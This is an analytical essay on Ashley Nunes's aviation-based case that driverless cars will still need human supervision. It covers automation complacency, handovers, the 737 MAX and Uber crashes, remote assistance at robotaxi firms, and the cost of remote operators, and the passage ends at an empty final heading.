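# Ashley Nunes on what aviation automation teaches about self-driving cars

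## Who is Ashley Nunes, and what do they argue from aviation?

Ashley Nunes is a transport and labour researcher with a doctorate in engineering psychology, the study of how people work with machines. In several articles, mostly from 2018 and 2019, Nunes drew on aviation to argue that self-driving cars will still need people, contrary to the common expectation that good enough software will take them out of driving altogether. Airliners have had autopilots for decades and still carry two pilots. Nunes expects that machines will likewise do much of the driving on roads, but that people will still have to watch over them and step in when they fail.

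### From air traffic control to cars

Nunes first studied air traffic controllers, in a doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The research examined whether there was scientific merit in raising the age at which controllers must retire, which in the United States was 56. Nunes and the psychologist Arthur Kramer compared Canadian controllers aged 53 to 64 with others aged 20 to 27. In the University of Illinois' *Still Competent after All These Years* (2009), Kramer says the older group did worse on simple memory and decision tasks unrelated to the job, but just as well as the younger group on tests that simulated it. Kramer's explanation is that decades of knowledge made up for slower recall and reactions. Nunes had moved to a company called CSSI by the time the study came out, according to Wood's *Controllers* (2009).

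That work is relevant to driverless cars because air traffic controllers supervise aircraft without flying them. They watch a system that mostly runs well, anticipate trouble and intervene from a distance.

Nunes then worked on transport policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and by 2019 also had a post at Harvard Law School. That year Nunes took part in a broadcast debate, "All Hail the Driverless Car!". According to Maine Public's *Intelligence Squared* (2019), the other debaters were Chris Urmson, who had helped build Google's self-driving car programme, Amitai Bin-Nun of the energy-security group SAFE, and Meredith Broussard, a data journalist who disputes that technology is always the answer to human problems. Later profiles describe Nunes as a former director of transportation policy at the Breakthrough Institute (Breakthrough Institute, *Ashley Nunes*) and a former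 policy director for competition at R Street, a free-market think tank (R Street, *Ashley Nunes*). Nunes now seems to be a senior research associate at Harvard Law School and an associate of Harvard's economics department, according to Harvard Summer School's undated *Ashley Nunes*. Harvard University's *Ashley Nunes* confirms the economics post only for 2023–24, when Nunes worked mainly on the economics of cutting carbon emissions. Nunes wrote the articles on driverless cars earlier in their career, before any company ran a large taxi service without drivers.

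### What "driverless" covers

Writers on this subject, including Nunes, use "self-driving" for very different machines. Driver assistance, of which Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example, steers and brakes while a human driver must keep watching the road. A driverless car drives itself within set conditions, such as a mapped part of one city, with no one at the wheel. Before removing the driver, a company usually tests its cars with a safety driver, a person in the vehicle whose job is to take over if the automation errs.

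Human oversight here means that a person, in the vehicle or elsewhere, can notice that automation is failing and act on it. In supervisory control, the machine does the task while a person watches and intervenes. Airline pilots already work this way for most of a flight. The aerospace researcher Amy Pritchett said in a talk at the US transport department's Volpe Center that pilots fly by hand for two to seven minutes of an average flight and spend the rest managing it.

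The meaning of "automated vehicle" has also changed since Nunes wrote. In 2018 it could just as easily mean a private Tesla with its owner in the driving seat as a robotaxi, a driverless car for hire. By the time of *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, it had become nearly a synonym for "robotaxi", largely because of Waymo, the American market leader, which runs its cars only in fleets.

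### The argument, step by step

Nunes made the argument set out below in pieces, in articles for different readers. The fullest statement about cars is *Driverless cars are not ready for the road*, published in The Independent in April 2018. The lesson from aviation comes from articles on aircraft for the Financial Times and BBC Future.

1. The software in a self-driving car learns from examples of traffic. If the car meets something that its training did not cover, Nunes writes in The Independent, how it will react is "anyone's guess".
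2. The software is also enormous, at tens of millions of lines of code. In the same article Nunes warns that more code creates more opportunity for systems to interact in unexpected ways, some of them dangerous to passengers.
3. Failures of both kinds may be rare, but they will happen, and so, Nunes concludes there, "someone must be able to act" when they do.
4. Aviation has lived with automation for longer than the car industry, and Nunes's reading of its history, in the Financial Times, is that automation changes the kind of labour that a system needs and does not end the need for it.
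5. Cars that drive themselves will therefore go on needing people.

The first premise concerns faults in learned behaviour, where no engineer wrote a rule for the case. The second concerns faults in ordinary software, where engineers wrote every rule but failed to foresee how the rules would combine. The second premise is weaker as a point about driverless cars in particular, because the functions that Nunes mentions as adding code (collision warning, voice control, live traffic updates) also exist in cars with human drivers.

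The main difficulty is in the third step. "The software will sometimes fail" implies that a person must be able to act only if a person could notice the failure in time and do better than the car would by itself, for instance by braking to a stop. Nunes assumes this in the 2018 article. Pilots do rescue aircraft from failing automation, so the fourth premise could support the assumption, but only if a car resembles an aircraft in the ways that matter.

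### Sixty-three interventions

Nunes wrote the Independent article just after two deaths. Walter Huang died in California when his Tesla Model X, with Autopilot on, hit a motorway barrier. Days earlier, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, had struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. Some commentators blamed Huang, whose hands were off the wheel in the seconds before the crash, and some blamed the state of the barrier. Most blamed immature technology, a view on which more testing will fix the problem and eventually end human involvement in driving. Nunes argues that human involvement "may dwindle, but it will not disappear", because society will not, and should not, allow it to disappear.

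Nunes cites Waymo's record in California in the previous year as evidence. Waymo's test cars drove over 350,000 miles autonomously, and human drivers intervened 63 times, or about once every 5,600 miles. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would have to take over about twice a year. Nunes calls the record impressive, then asks whether anyone could guarantee the same outcome without human oversight, and few people, if any, would say yes.

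By that count, control still passed from one of the world's most advanced systems to the safety driver every few thousand miles in 2017. Nobody could have removed the safety drivers and assumed that nothing would change.

It is much harder to say how dangerous the cars would have been without safety drivers. Nunes writes that the driver had to intervene 63 times "to keep the vehicle safe", but a safety driver may also take over out of caution, when the car would have coped, or to move it after it has stopped in an awkward place. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the interventions would otherwise have ended in a crash. The drivers then prevented 63*p* crashes, and an unattended car would have crashed about once every 5,600/*p* miles. If *p* is 1, as Nunes's wording implies, that is a crash every 5,600 miles, which no reasonable regulator would allow. If *p* is one in a hundred, it is a crash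 every 560,000 miles. The two cases call for opposite policies, and 63 interventions are consistent with both. Choosing between them would require working out, probably in simulation, what the car would have done next in each intervention.

The count can also mislead in the other direction, because it leaves out times when the driver should have stepped in but didn't.

Nunes ends the 2018 article by telling readers to expect human drivers to stick around until there is a "guarantee" of technological perfection. Manufacturers have yet to promise that, as Nunes says, but no human driver could promise it either. A city deciding whether to admit driverless cars would more naturally ask whether they crash less than the drivers they replace. Without that guarantee, Waymo counts more than 270 million miles of fully autonomous operation up to the end of June 2026, over 750 times the distance in Nunes's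 example. As a forecast about who would be sitting in the car, Nunes's statement has failed for Waymo. Nunes does not discuss in the article whether people outside the car would still oversee it.

### What Nunes takes from aircraft

In the Financial Times, Nunes wrote about the March 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, the second of two accidents in which automated flight controls played a part. MIT News quotes the central claim: "The more automated the system, the more crucial the human operator becomes." Nunes's reason is that automation changes the type of labour needed but does not eliminate the demand for it. This reason is easier to accept than the claim, because a firm that automates a task may need fewer operators and more programmers, mechanics and inspectors without the operator becoming any more important. The claim also requires that the failures left to the operator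 are the hard ones. In another Financial Times article, about the American regulator's certification of the same aircraft, Nunes made the more general observation that robots, like humans, remain imperfect, according to MIT News.

In the 2019 BBC Future article, Nunes doubted that pilotless airliners would save money as easily as promised. Airbus and Boeing were then promoting the idea, and the bank UBS had estimated that it could save the industry upwards of $35 billion a year. The autopilot dates from 1912 and handles data faster and more reliably than any pilot, yet autopilot failures have contributed to several crashes, and regulators approve its use only with a human pilot watching. Removing the pilot, on this view, would replace pilots' mistakes with programmers' mistakes. Engineers missed a software error in the Boeing 787 that, regulators warned in 2015, could shut down electrical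 power and lead to a loss of control. They also missed bugs in the Airbus A350 that could disable some of its avionics.

A phrase about aircraft from this article, as quoted by MIT News, best sums up Nunes's position: "Autonomous does not mean humanless". The nearest equivalent for cars is a complaint in the Independent that "driverless" had become synonymous with "humanless".

The same article includes an example that is awkward for Nunes. Airliners used to carry a third crew member, the flight engineer, who monitored the instruments and helped with troubleshooting. Better technology made the job obsolete, and manufacturers switched to two-person cockpits despite long resistance from the pilots' union. Nunes uses the example to show how unions can delay automation, but it also shows that automation eliminated a monitoring job. Aviation's record supports the view that some people stay, but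 it doesn't show which ones or how many.

The National Academies' *Driverless Motor Vehicles Not Yet Ready for Prime Time* draws a similar lesson from aviation. According to it, airliners still have pilots because designers lack satisfactory answers to two questions: what happens if the automation fails, and what happens if it meets circumstances they did not anticipate. Driverless cars will probably not win wide public acceptance until car designers can answer both. On this view, a person is needed only until engineers solve these problems. Nunes sometimes writes this way too ("until that happens") and sometimes as though the need were permanent.

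### A modest claim and a strong one

Nunes's texts support two conclusions. The weaker one, that people will stay somewhere in the system, is easier to defend than the stronger one, that a person must be able to take control when the automation fails.

The modest claim, that "autonomous does not mean humanless", also appears in the remark to Financial Times readers about the changing type of labour. It is very probably true, partly because it rules out so little. *Regulating Robotaxis* includes automated metro lines and lifts that "outgrew their attendants" among its precedents for driverless transport. A lift still needs mechanics and someone to answer the emergency telephone, but nobody stands inside ready to take the controls. A driverless taxi service could satisfy the modest claim in the same way, with cleaners, technicians and a help line.

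Nunes makes the strong claim in the Independent, saying first that someone must be able to act and then that human drivers will remain. These statements differ slightly, since "someone" could be sitting in an office. In the BBC Future article, Nunes considers having a pilot on the ground back up a single pilot in the air, but doubts that the ground pilot could safely watch several aircraft at once. The claim is plainest in the title of a 2018 Nature comment that Nunes wrote with Bryan Reimer and Joseph Coughlin of MIT's AgeLab, "People must retain control of autonomous vehicles". Much of the comment concerned regulation, and MIT News summarises it as a warning that existing law did not account well enough for the risks.

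Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, objected to the comment in *Nature article on driverless cars*, a message to a mailing list (Ladkin, 2018). Ladkin wrote that Nunes and the co-authors recommended supervisory control without addressing any of its known, unsolved problems. A supporter of full automation could reply that those problems make a supervised car worse than an unsupervised one. Ladkin did not endorse that reply but wanted it debated. The two deaths with which Nunes opened the Independent article give the reply some support, because both cars had a person at the wheel whose job was to watch the road.

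## What has aviation learned about people who supervise automation?

Aviation researchers have studied several of the unsolved problems of supervisory control for decades, although Ladkin did not list them. People monitor a usually reliable machine less well once they come to trust it, which researchers call automation complacency. Handovers, in which the machine passes control to a person, often come at short notice and catch the person unprepared. People can also lose manual or mental skills when a machine does the task most of the time, which is called skill degradation.

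Despite these problems, airlines have a very good safety record. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, puts the airline accident rate for 2019 at 1.13 per million flights, 60% lower than in 2001. Automation is partly responsible for the improvement, but it also contributes to many of the remaining accidents. According to Fortune's *Deadly Lion Air Crash Sheds Light on the Dark Side* (2018), a 2013 US Federal Aviation Administration review of 26 accidents over a decade found that in more than 60% of them, pilots had made errors after automated systems shut down abruptly or behaved unexpectedly. That figure can't show whether automation does more harm than good, because it leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident or a pilot recovered from a system failure.

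### Automation complacency

Complacency comes mostly from experience, not from a flaw in character. A person new to a machine checks it often. Nearly every check finds nothing wrong, so checking starts to seem pointless and attention drifts. When the machine does fail, the person notices late or not at all.

As a machine becomes more reliable, fewer of its supervisor's checks reveal a problem. At Waymo's 2017 rate of one intervention every 5,600 miles, a safety driver averaging 30 miles an hour would have gone about 187 hours, or 23 eight-hour shifts, between interventions. In a car ten times as reliable, the gap would be about a working year.

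Google saw the effect in 2012, when it let employees use its self-driving cars for the motorway part of their commutes. The employees knew they had to watch the road and that cameras were filming them. According to Gottlieb's *When Robots Take the Wheel* (2018), one still turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop.

Arathi Sethumadhavan, a psychologist then at Texas Tech University, ran a more careful test. She trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator and gave each of them one of four kinds of automation, which Wood (2009), in *Less automation better for controllers*, describes:

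- colour-coding of each aircraft's altitude, which left the person to spot conflicts
- highlighting of possible collisions
- recommendations for avoiding collisions
- automatic resolution of conflicts, with no action by the person

At random moments the simulation froze, and participants had to recall the positions, altitudes, headings, destinations and call signs of the aircraft. This measured their situation awareness, or how well they knew what was going on. The colour-coding group did far better than the others. Sethumadhavan (2009) reported in *Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance* that the other three groups also took significantly longer to detect an upcoming collision when the automation was unreliable. In her dissertation, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, she traces the delay to poorer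 awareness of altitude and destination in particular.

Sethumadhavan expected one failure to make people more careful, so she put them through another. The groups with more automation were still slower. This may be because people take in less about a task when they aren't doing it, even if they have become suspicious of the machine. Misplaced trust alone is a less likely explanation, since the first failure should have reduced that trust.

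The participants had only brief training, and professional controllers might do better. The experiment also compared what the automation did, rather than how often it failed, so it is only indirect evidence for the link with reliability.

Both pilots and drivers tend to pay less attention when automation is on, according to studies that the researchers Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins reviewed in 2019. In the early decades of cockpit automation, pilots were often confused about how it worked and let their attention drift while it was on, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and Drivers*. Drivers monitor the road less as their cars become more automated. In a 2018 survey by a European car safety group, 11% of drivers believed they could nap, read a newspaper or watch a film with a motorway driving system switched on.

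### Handover

In a handover, a person has to notice that the machine can no longer handle the situation, work out what it was doing and what has gone wrong, choose a response and carry it out. An alarm helps only with noticing. Greater reliability makes the other steps harder, because engineers tend to remove the common, simple failures first. The remaining failures are rarer and stranger, and the person handling them has gone longer without doing the task.

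Gottlieb cites two studies of how long drivers take to regain control. They took five to eight seconds in a Virginia Tech study and as long as 17 seconds in one by the American road safety regulator. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers more than a quarter of a mile in 17 seconds. Even after taking the wheel, a driver may not understand the traffic well enough to make a good decision, which worried Google after its commuting trial.

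More time does not guarantee a safe handover. In June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic when ice blocked its sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the protections that normally keep it from stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stopped producing enough lift and the aircraft stalled. The crew never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

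The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the impact, many times what a driver could expect. The engines worked, and the aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had held a normal attitude and power setting. But they had to work this out at night from confusing instruments and alarms, with little experience of flying by hand at high altitude. The accident is evidence that a person who is present, qualified and alerted may still not be ready to take over.

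### Skill degradation

Pilots who seldom fly by hand lose some of their skills. The loss goes unnoticed until the automation fails and the pilot needs those skills. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told Gottlieb that this problem "gets worse as automation gets more reliable". Najmedin Meshkati, who teaches aviation safety at the University of Southern California, adds that younger pilots trained on automated aircraft may never acquire the skills. Mohrmann notes that one newer route to an airline licence has cut flying time in small aircraft from 200 hours to 120.

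Pilots who fly with automation keep their handling skills better than their thinking skills. In 2014 Casner, then at NASA, and colleagues published a study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but they had "more frequent and significant problems" with navigation and with recognising that an instrument had failed, Fortune reports. The difficulty recognising failures matters because the Air France 447 accident began with an instrument failure.

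A separate study by Casner and others in 2013 found that flying had become so safe that pilots rarely faced emergencies at work. The researchers recommended more realistic and complex training, with more practice at emergencies that arise when automation is off.

If skill matters in this way, people who are better at the manual task should also be better at stepping in when automation fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*. They first measured participants' manual skill by asking them to judge whether pairs of aircraft were on course to conflict. Participants then supervised automation that partly or fully handled detecting and resolving conflicts, and had to intervene when it failed. The more skilled participants intervened faster and more accurately.

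However, manual skill left much of the variation in performance unexplained, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest that supervision may draw on other mental abilities. Practice at flying or driving by hand would then help but not be enough. Their experiment compared people with different levels of skill, so it shows that skill helps a supervisor, but not how quickly people lose that skill when they use automation.

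### The 737 MAX: automation that fought its pilots

In the cases so far, the automation stopped and the person failed to take over well. But in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the second of which prompted Nunes's Financial Times article, the automation kept acting.

Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor gave false readings soon after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots used a switch to raise it, and MCAS pushed it down again. Fortune reports that this happened more than two dozen times before the final dive, which killed all 189 people on board. The false readings also set off a loud device that shakes the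 control column to warn of a stall, and other systems were failing too.

These pilots were fighting the aircraft the whole time, so they were not complacent. They needed to work out which automatic system was moving the nose and switch it off. Boeing stressed that the pilots had trained for a procedure that should have overcome the malfunction. The night before, a different crew had faced the same emergency, shut off MCAS and landed.

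That earlier flight is excellent evidence for Nunes's strong claim that someone must be able to take control, because without its pilots the aircraft would probably have crashed a day sooner. But another trained crew faced the same fault the next day and could not save the aircraft, so engineers cannot count on pilots to rescue an aircraft from its automation.

Five months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, although Boeing had by then told pilots how to deactivate MCAS. In a commentary on the Ethiopian investigation, FlightGlobal attributes the faulty readings to a bird striking the sensor. It condemns Boeing's design, but also complains that investigators ignored the crew's performance, and argues that the pilots had effectively lost control before MCAS activated. Even if this is right, it doesn't excuse the design. As FlightGlobal itself says, the case that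 MCAS was safe should have rested on an assessment of how well crews would understand and respond to it.

### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from a crossing. According to the NTSB's 2019 findings, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, and relied on the safety driver to intervene in an emergency.

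The safety driver was looking down at a phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

This crash was mainly a case of complacency, though watching a phone is a more serious lapse than letting one's mind wander. Skill had little to do with it, since any attentive driver might have braked, and there was no real handover because the car gave no useful warning. Uber's cars still made plenty of mistakes at that stage, so people can stop paying attention to a machine even when it is not very reliable.

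### Nunes's own research on aviation

Nunes and Kramer's study of ageing controllers is relevant to skill, though it did not test automation. Older people who had never been controllers did much worse on the simulated control tasks than the older controllers, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Older air traffic controllers perform as well as young on job-related tasks*. Practice at the job therefore seems to have protected the controllers' performance. Nunes and Kramer wrote that older adults may be highly proficient "given substantial experience", as quoted in AVweb's *Study Shows Older Controllers Can Do The Job*.

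Automation takes away some of that experience. Controllers who mostly watched a machine would presumably have less protection against ageing, although the study did not test this. The protection may also be weakest in unfamiliar emergencies. Kramer said that the simulated tasks represented controllers' everyday work, but Mohrmann argues that making sense of a new kind of failure depends heavily on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar things, which had declined in Nunes and Kramer's older controllers.

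Nunes also studied how information reaches pilots. Neurotree's *Ashley Nunes, Ph.D* lists papers on how clutter in a cockpit display affects pilots' attention, and on whether pilots do better when they see messages, hear them, or both.

Nunes and Tom Laursen also wrote a paper on the factors behind the mid-air collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002. All 71 people on board died. Both planes had collision-avoidance systems, which instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. An air traffic controller, who could not see these instructions, told the Russian crew to descend, and they did. One of their manuals called the collision-avoidance system "a backup to the ATC system", which could suggest that the controller's instructions took priority.

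In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules so that when the machine's instruction conflicts with the controller's, pilots follow the machine's. Pilots still carry out the manoeuvre, and may refuse if it would endanger the aircraft. But because the rule puts the machine's instruction ahead of a human supervisor's, the title of the Nature comment, "People must retain control", is too simple a summary of what the industry learned.

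Little of this research appears in Nunes's articles on self-driving cars. In the Independent article, Nunes assumes that a person who has been watching for hours could take over and perform well. Nunes comes closest to the problem in the BBC Future article, when doubting that one pilot on the ground could safely watch several aircraft. The claim in the Financial Times that operators become more crucial as systems become more automated omits the research's other lesson, that operators also tend to become worse at the job.

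### Could supervision be worse than full automation?

Ladkin put up for debate the possibility that a supervised car could be worse than an unsupervised one. Suppose that an unsupervised car would crash *f* times per million miles, and that a supervisor prevents a share *s* of those crashes but causes *h* new ones by intervening wrongly. The supervised car then crashes *f*(1 − *s*) + *h* times per million miles, which is worse than *f* only if *h* is greater than *fs*, the number of crashes the supervisor prevents over that distance. If the supervisor merely stops paying attention, *s* falls to zero and the car is as safe as an unsupervised one.

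However, mistaken interventions could cause harm, and they matter more as cars improve. In an invented example where *f* is 10, *s* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.5, supervision cuts the crash rate from 10 to 2.5. If better software then lowers *f* to 0.5, complacency and lost skill lower *s* to 0.4, and *h* stays the same, supervision raises the crash rate from 0.5 to 0.8. In practice *h* might fall as well, since supervisors would intervene less often. Determining whether supervision makes a real car safer requires measurements of *s* and *h*, which none of the studies above provides.

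Supervision can also do harm by making a company less cautious. Uber could send its test car out at night in 2018 because a person was there to catch the errors. It would hardly have sent the car out with an empty driver's seat, so a poor safeguard helped put a dangerous car on the road. Boeing likewise expected pilots to deal with a faulty MCAS. A supervisor's presence can therefore raise *f* itself, and when it does, an inattentive supervisor is no longer harmless.

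Nunes's best reply is that trained staff with a defined job are different from ordinary drivers. This is an inference, as no source was found in which Nunes makes the reply. An owner can buy a car with driver assistance and use it the same day without instruction, while airline pilots train for emergencies, take regular tests and work in pairs. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Casner and Hutchins say better training about automation helped lower the crash rate of American airlines. Aircraft and warning systems improved over the same decades, so it's hard to say how much training contributed.

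The Tempe crash is an obvious problem for this reply, because Uber's safety driver was also an employee whose job was to watch the road. Nunes could answer that Uber managed the job badly, and the NTSB's criticisms support that. The Lion Air crash is harder to answer, because its two pilots were professionals working together in an industry that takes training seriously.

Changing the supervisor's job might help more than training people better for it. Sethumadhavan's colour-coding group did best with a system that helped them but left them to find the conflicts. In 2026 Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues reported on a digital assistant for controllers. It is part of a line of research on adaptive automation, which changes how much the machine does as demand varies, partly to keep the controller engaged. It is hard to see how to do the same for someone who watches a car drive itself all day, since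 the car leaves them almost nothing to do.

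## What would a safe driverless service need, on Nunes's view?

When the automation fails in a car with no driver, any person who steps in has to do so from outside the car. In an article for Wired, Nunes called for legislation on teleoperators, the people who remotely assist robotaxis in emergencies that need human judgement. According to MIT News, Nunes wrote that society will get the benefits of self-driving technology only if "safety and profitability go hand-in-hand". MIT News mentions no specific demands, and no source was found in which Nunes proposes a limit on cars per operator, a maximum workload or a training standard. Nunes's other articles suggest that such a law would have to settle, among other things, how many cars one operator can cover and how to judge whether that operator is good enough.

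Nunes approves of remote control in principle, writing in a 2019 column for Nature that technology companies were "rightly" developing it as a further layer of oversight. Others doubted that it could work. Michael Jackson, replying to Ladkin on the system safety mailing list in 2018, argued that critical situations arise much faster in cars than in aircraft, and that overseeing several cars remotely would be "an even more impossible job" than overseeing one from inside. That objection is strong if remote operators have to prevent crashes, but most companies now give them a different job.

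### How remote help works

In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Their replies describe much the same procedure:

1. The car's software detects a situation that it can't resolve with confidence, such as an unusual road closure.
2. The car slows or stops if necessary and sends a request, often with a proposed plan.
3. A remote operator studies the camera images and approves the plan or suggests another.
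4. The software compares the advice with what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. If no usable answer arrives, the car stops somewhere safe, and the company may send someone to move it.

At a blocked pick-up area, for example, an operator at Motional might suggest two lane changes to get round the queue. Waymo's cars often keep driving while they wait for an answer, and Waymo says in its reply that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before anyone answers.

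All of this is advice, whereas in remote driving a person outside the car steers, brakes or accelerates. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that Aurora's staff cannot drive its trucks this way, and May Mobility, Motional and Nuro gave similar assurances. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take control of a car that has stopped or almost stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, which it had never used outside training. In China, Baidu launched its robotaxis with remote operators who could take control if necessary, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025).

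The distinction matters less when the advice is wrong. Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, citing a federal investigation, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. Software can reject a path that would hit something its sensors detect, but it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that such staff are drivers "in a practical sense", whatever companies call them.

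Koopman also points out that the arrangement depends on the car detecting when it needs help. Waymo's operators do not watch its cars, so if the software misreads a scene without detecting the error, it sends no request and nobody outside the car knows that anything is wrong. In The Independent, Nunes wanted someone able to act both when automation "simply fails" and when it "behaves inappropriately". Remote advice can help a car that has stopped because its software is stuck. It can do almost nothing about a car that is doing the wrong thing without detecting the error, which was the more dangerous of the two failures in Nunes's own examples. Human oversight, as defined here, includes noticing the failure, so Waymo's remote operators provide only part of it.

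### What the companies disclosed

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its remote staff step in. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't material because the software resolves most of them itself. That is a fair objection to the raw number, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo didn't disclose that either. As a result, the public now knows less about how often people help Waymo's cars than it did in 2018, when Nunes could cite 63 interventions for the previous year.

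Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions fell, but they suggest that here too engineers dealt with the most common problem first.

Waymo had about 70 remote operators on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is roughly 43 cars per operator, or fewer if some were parked. About half the operators were in the Philippines and held local driving licences, not American ones, which Markey's office criticised.

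It also criticised the delay between car and operator. Waymo's median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres abroad. May Mobility's was 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote advice. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds. But the operator also needs time to look and think, and Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", in which the car would travel many times as far. For that reason, the company leaves collision avoidance entirely to the software.

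Even a short delay can make advice about something that changes quickly out of date. Missy Cummings, who draws lessons for car companies from the American military's experience with drones, describes a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video. The light had already turned red, Axios reports.

Working conditions also vary a good deal. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with breaks. Tesla's typically spend seven and a half hours of a shift in the seat. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Attention drifts quickly when people supervise reliable machines, so May Mobility's arrangement looks the most cautious, although its staff answer requests rather than just watch a screen.

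### The rules on remote staff

California adopted the closest thing to Nunes's proposed law on 28 April 2026. Its new regulations set licensing qualifications, permits and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order from local officials. The state is phasing the rules in. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

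Since the same date, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a notice to the company, which has 72 hours to respond. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that companies must report system failures and immobilised cars. These duties could reveal some of the missing evidence. But the DMV's announcement mentions no limit on how many cars one operator may oversee, and that number largely determines what remote oversight costs.

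Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. He asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and began work on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Oversight against cost

Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, a colleague at MIT, estimated the cost of remote oversight in a study of robotaxis in San Francisco, later published as Nunes and Hernandez (2020), *Autonomous taxis & public health*. Niedermeyer (2019), in *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis*, describes their figure of $211,662 a year as the cost of safety oversight by remote teleoperation employees, but does not give the hours or the number of staff behind it. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, so the figure would pay for one such post at about $24 an hour.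 If the figure does cover one post, the cost per car depends on how many cars share that post.

| Cars per post | Cost per car per year | Cost per car per day | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $211,662 | $580 | $3.02 |
| 10 | $21,166 | $58 | $0.30 |
| 40 | $5,292 | $14.50 | $0.08 |

The last column assumes 70,000 miles a year, roughly what Waymo's weekly mileage implies for each of its cars. Niedermeyer reports that Nunes and Hernandez put the full cost of owning and running an ordinary car at 72 cents a mile. One remote operator per car would alone cost about four times that. Nunes and Hernandez concluded that robotaxis could compete with older cars only if remote operators earned well below the minimum wage, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019).

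A company therefore has a strong reason to give each operator more cars. But an operator who has to watch ten cars, dividing their time equally, can look at each for only six seconds a minute. With forty cars, that falls to a second and a half. In either case, the operator couldn't be expected to notice a car drifting towards a cyclist. Someone who watches a single, very reliable car all day is likely to become complacent. NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026) describes a proposed system meant to keep remote operators alert while they monitor several vehicles.

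If operators only answer requests, the problem is waiting time. Suppose one operator serves *N* cars, each car sends *r* requests an hour, and a request takes *t* hours on average to answer. The operator is then busy for a fraction *b* = *Nrt* of the time. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is *tb*/(1 − *b*). As an invented example, suppose each car sends one request an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds on average. With ten cars, the operator is busy 8% of the time and the average wait is about 3 seconds. With forty cars, the operator is busy 33% of the time and the wait is 15 seconds. With a hundred, the operator is busy 83% of the time and the wait is two and a half minutes. Because the wait grows slowly at first and then very fast, a company that adds cars gradually may get little warning before waits become long.

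Waymo avoids much of this by sending requests to a shared pool. Seventy operators are rarely all busy at once, so random bunching causes little delay. A pool doesn't help much when the requests have a common cause. If a power cut put out the traffic lights and a thousand cars sent requests together, seventy operators taking 30 seconds per request would need about seven minutes to reach the last one. Some of the waiting cars would block streets that emergency services needed. A rule that set only an average number of cars per operator would not prevent such delays, so a law of the kind Nunes wants would do better to set a maximum waiting time and make companies show that they can meet it in a surge.

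### Flying hours and tested skill

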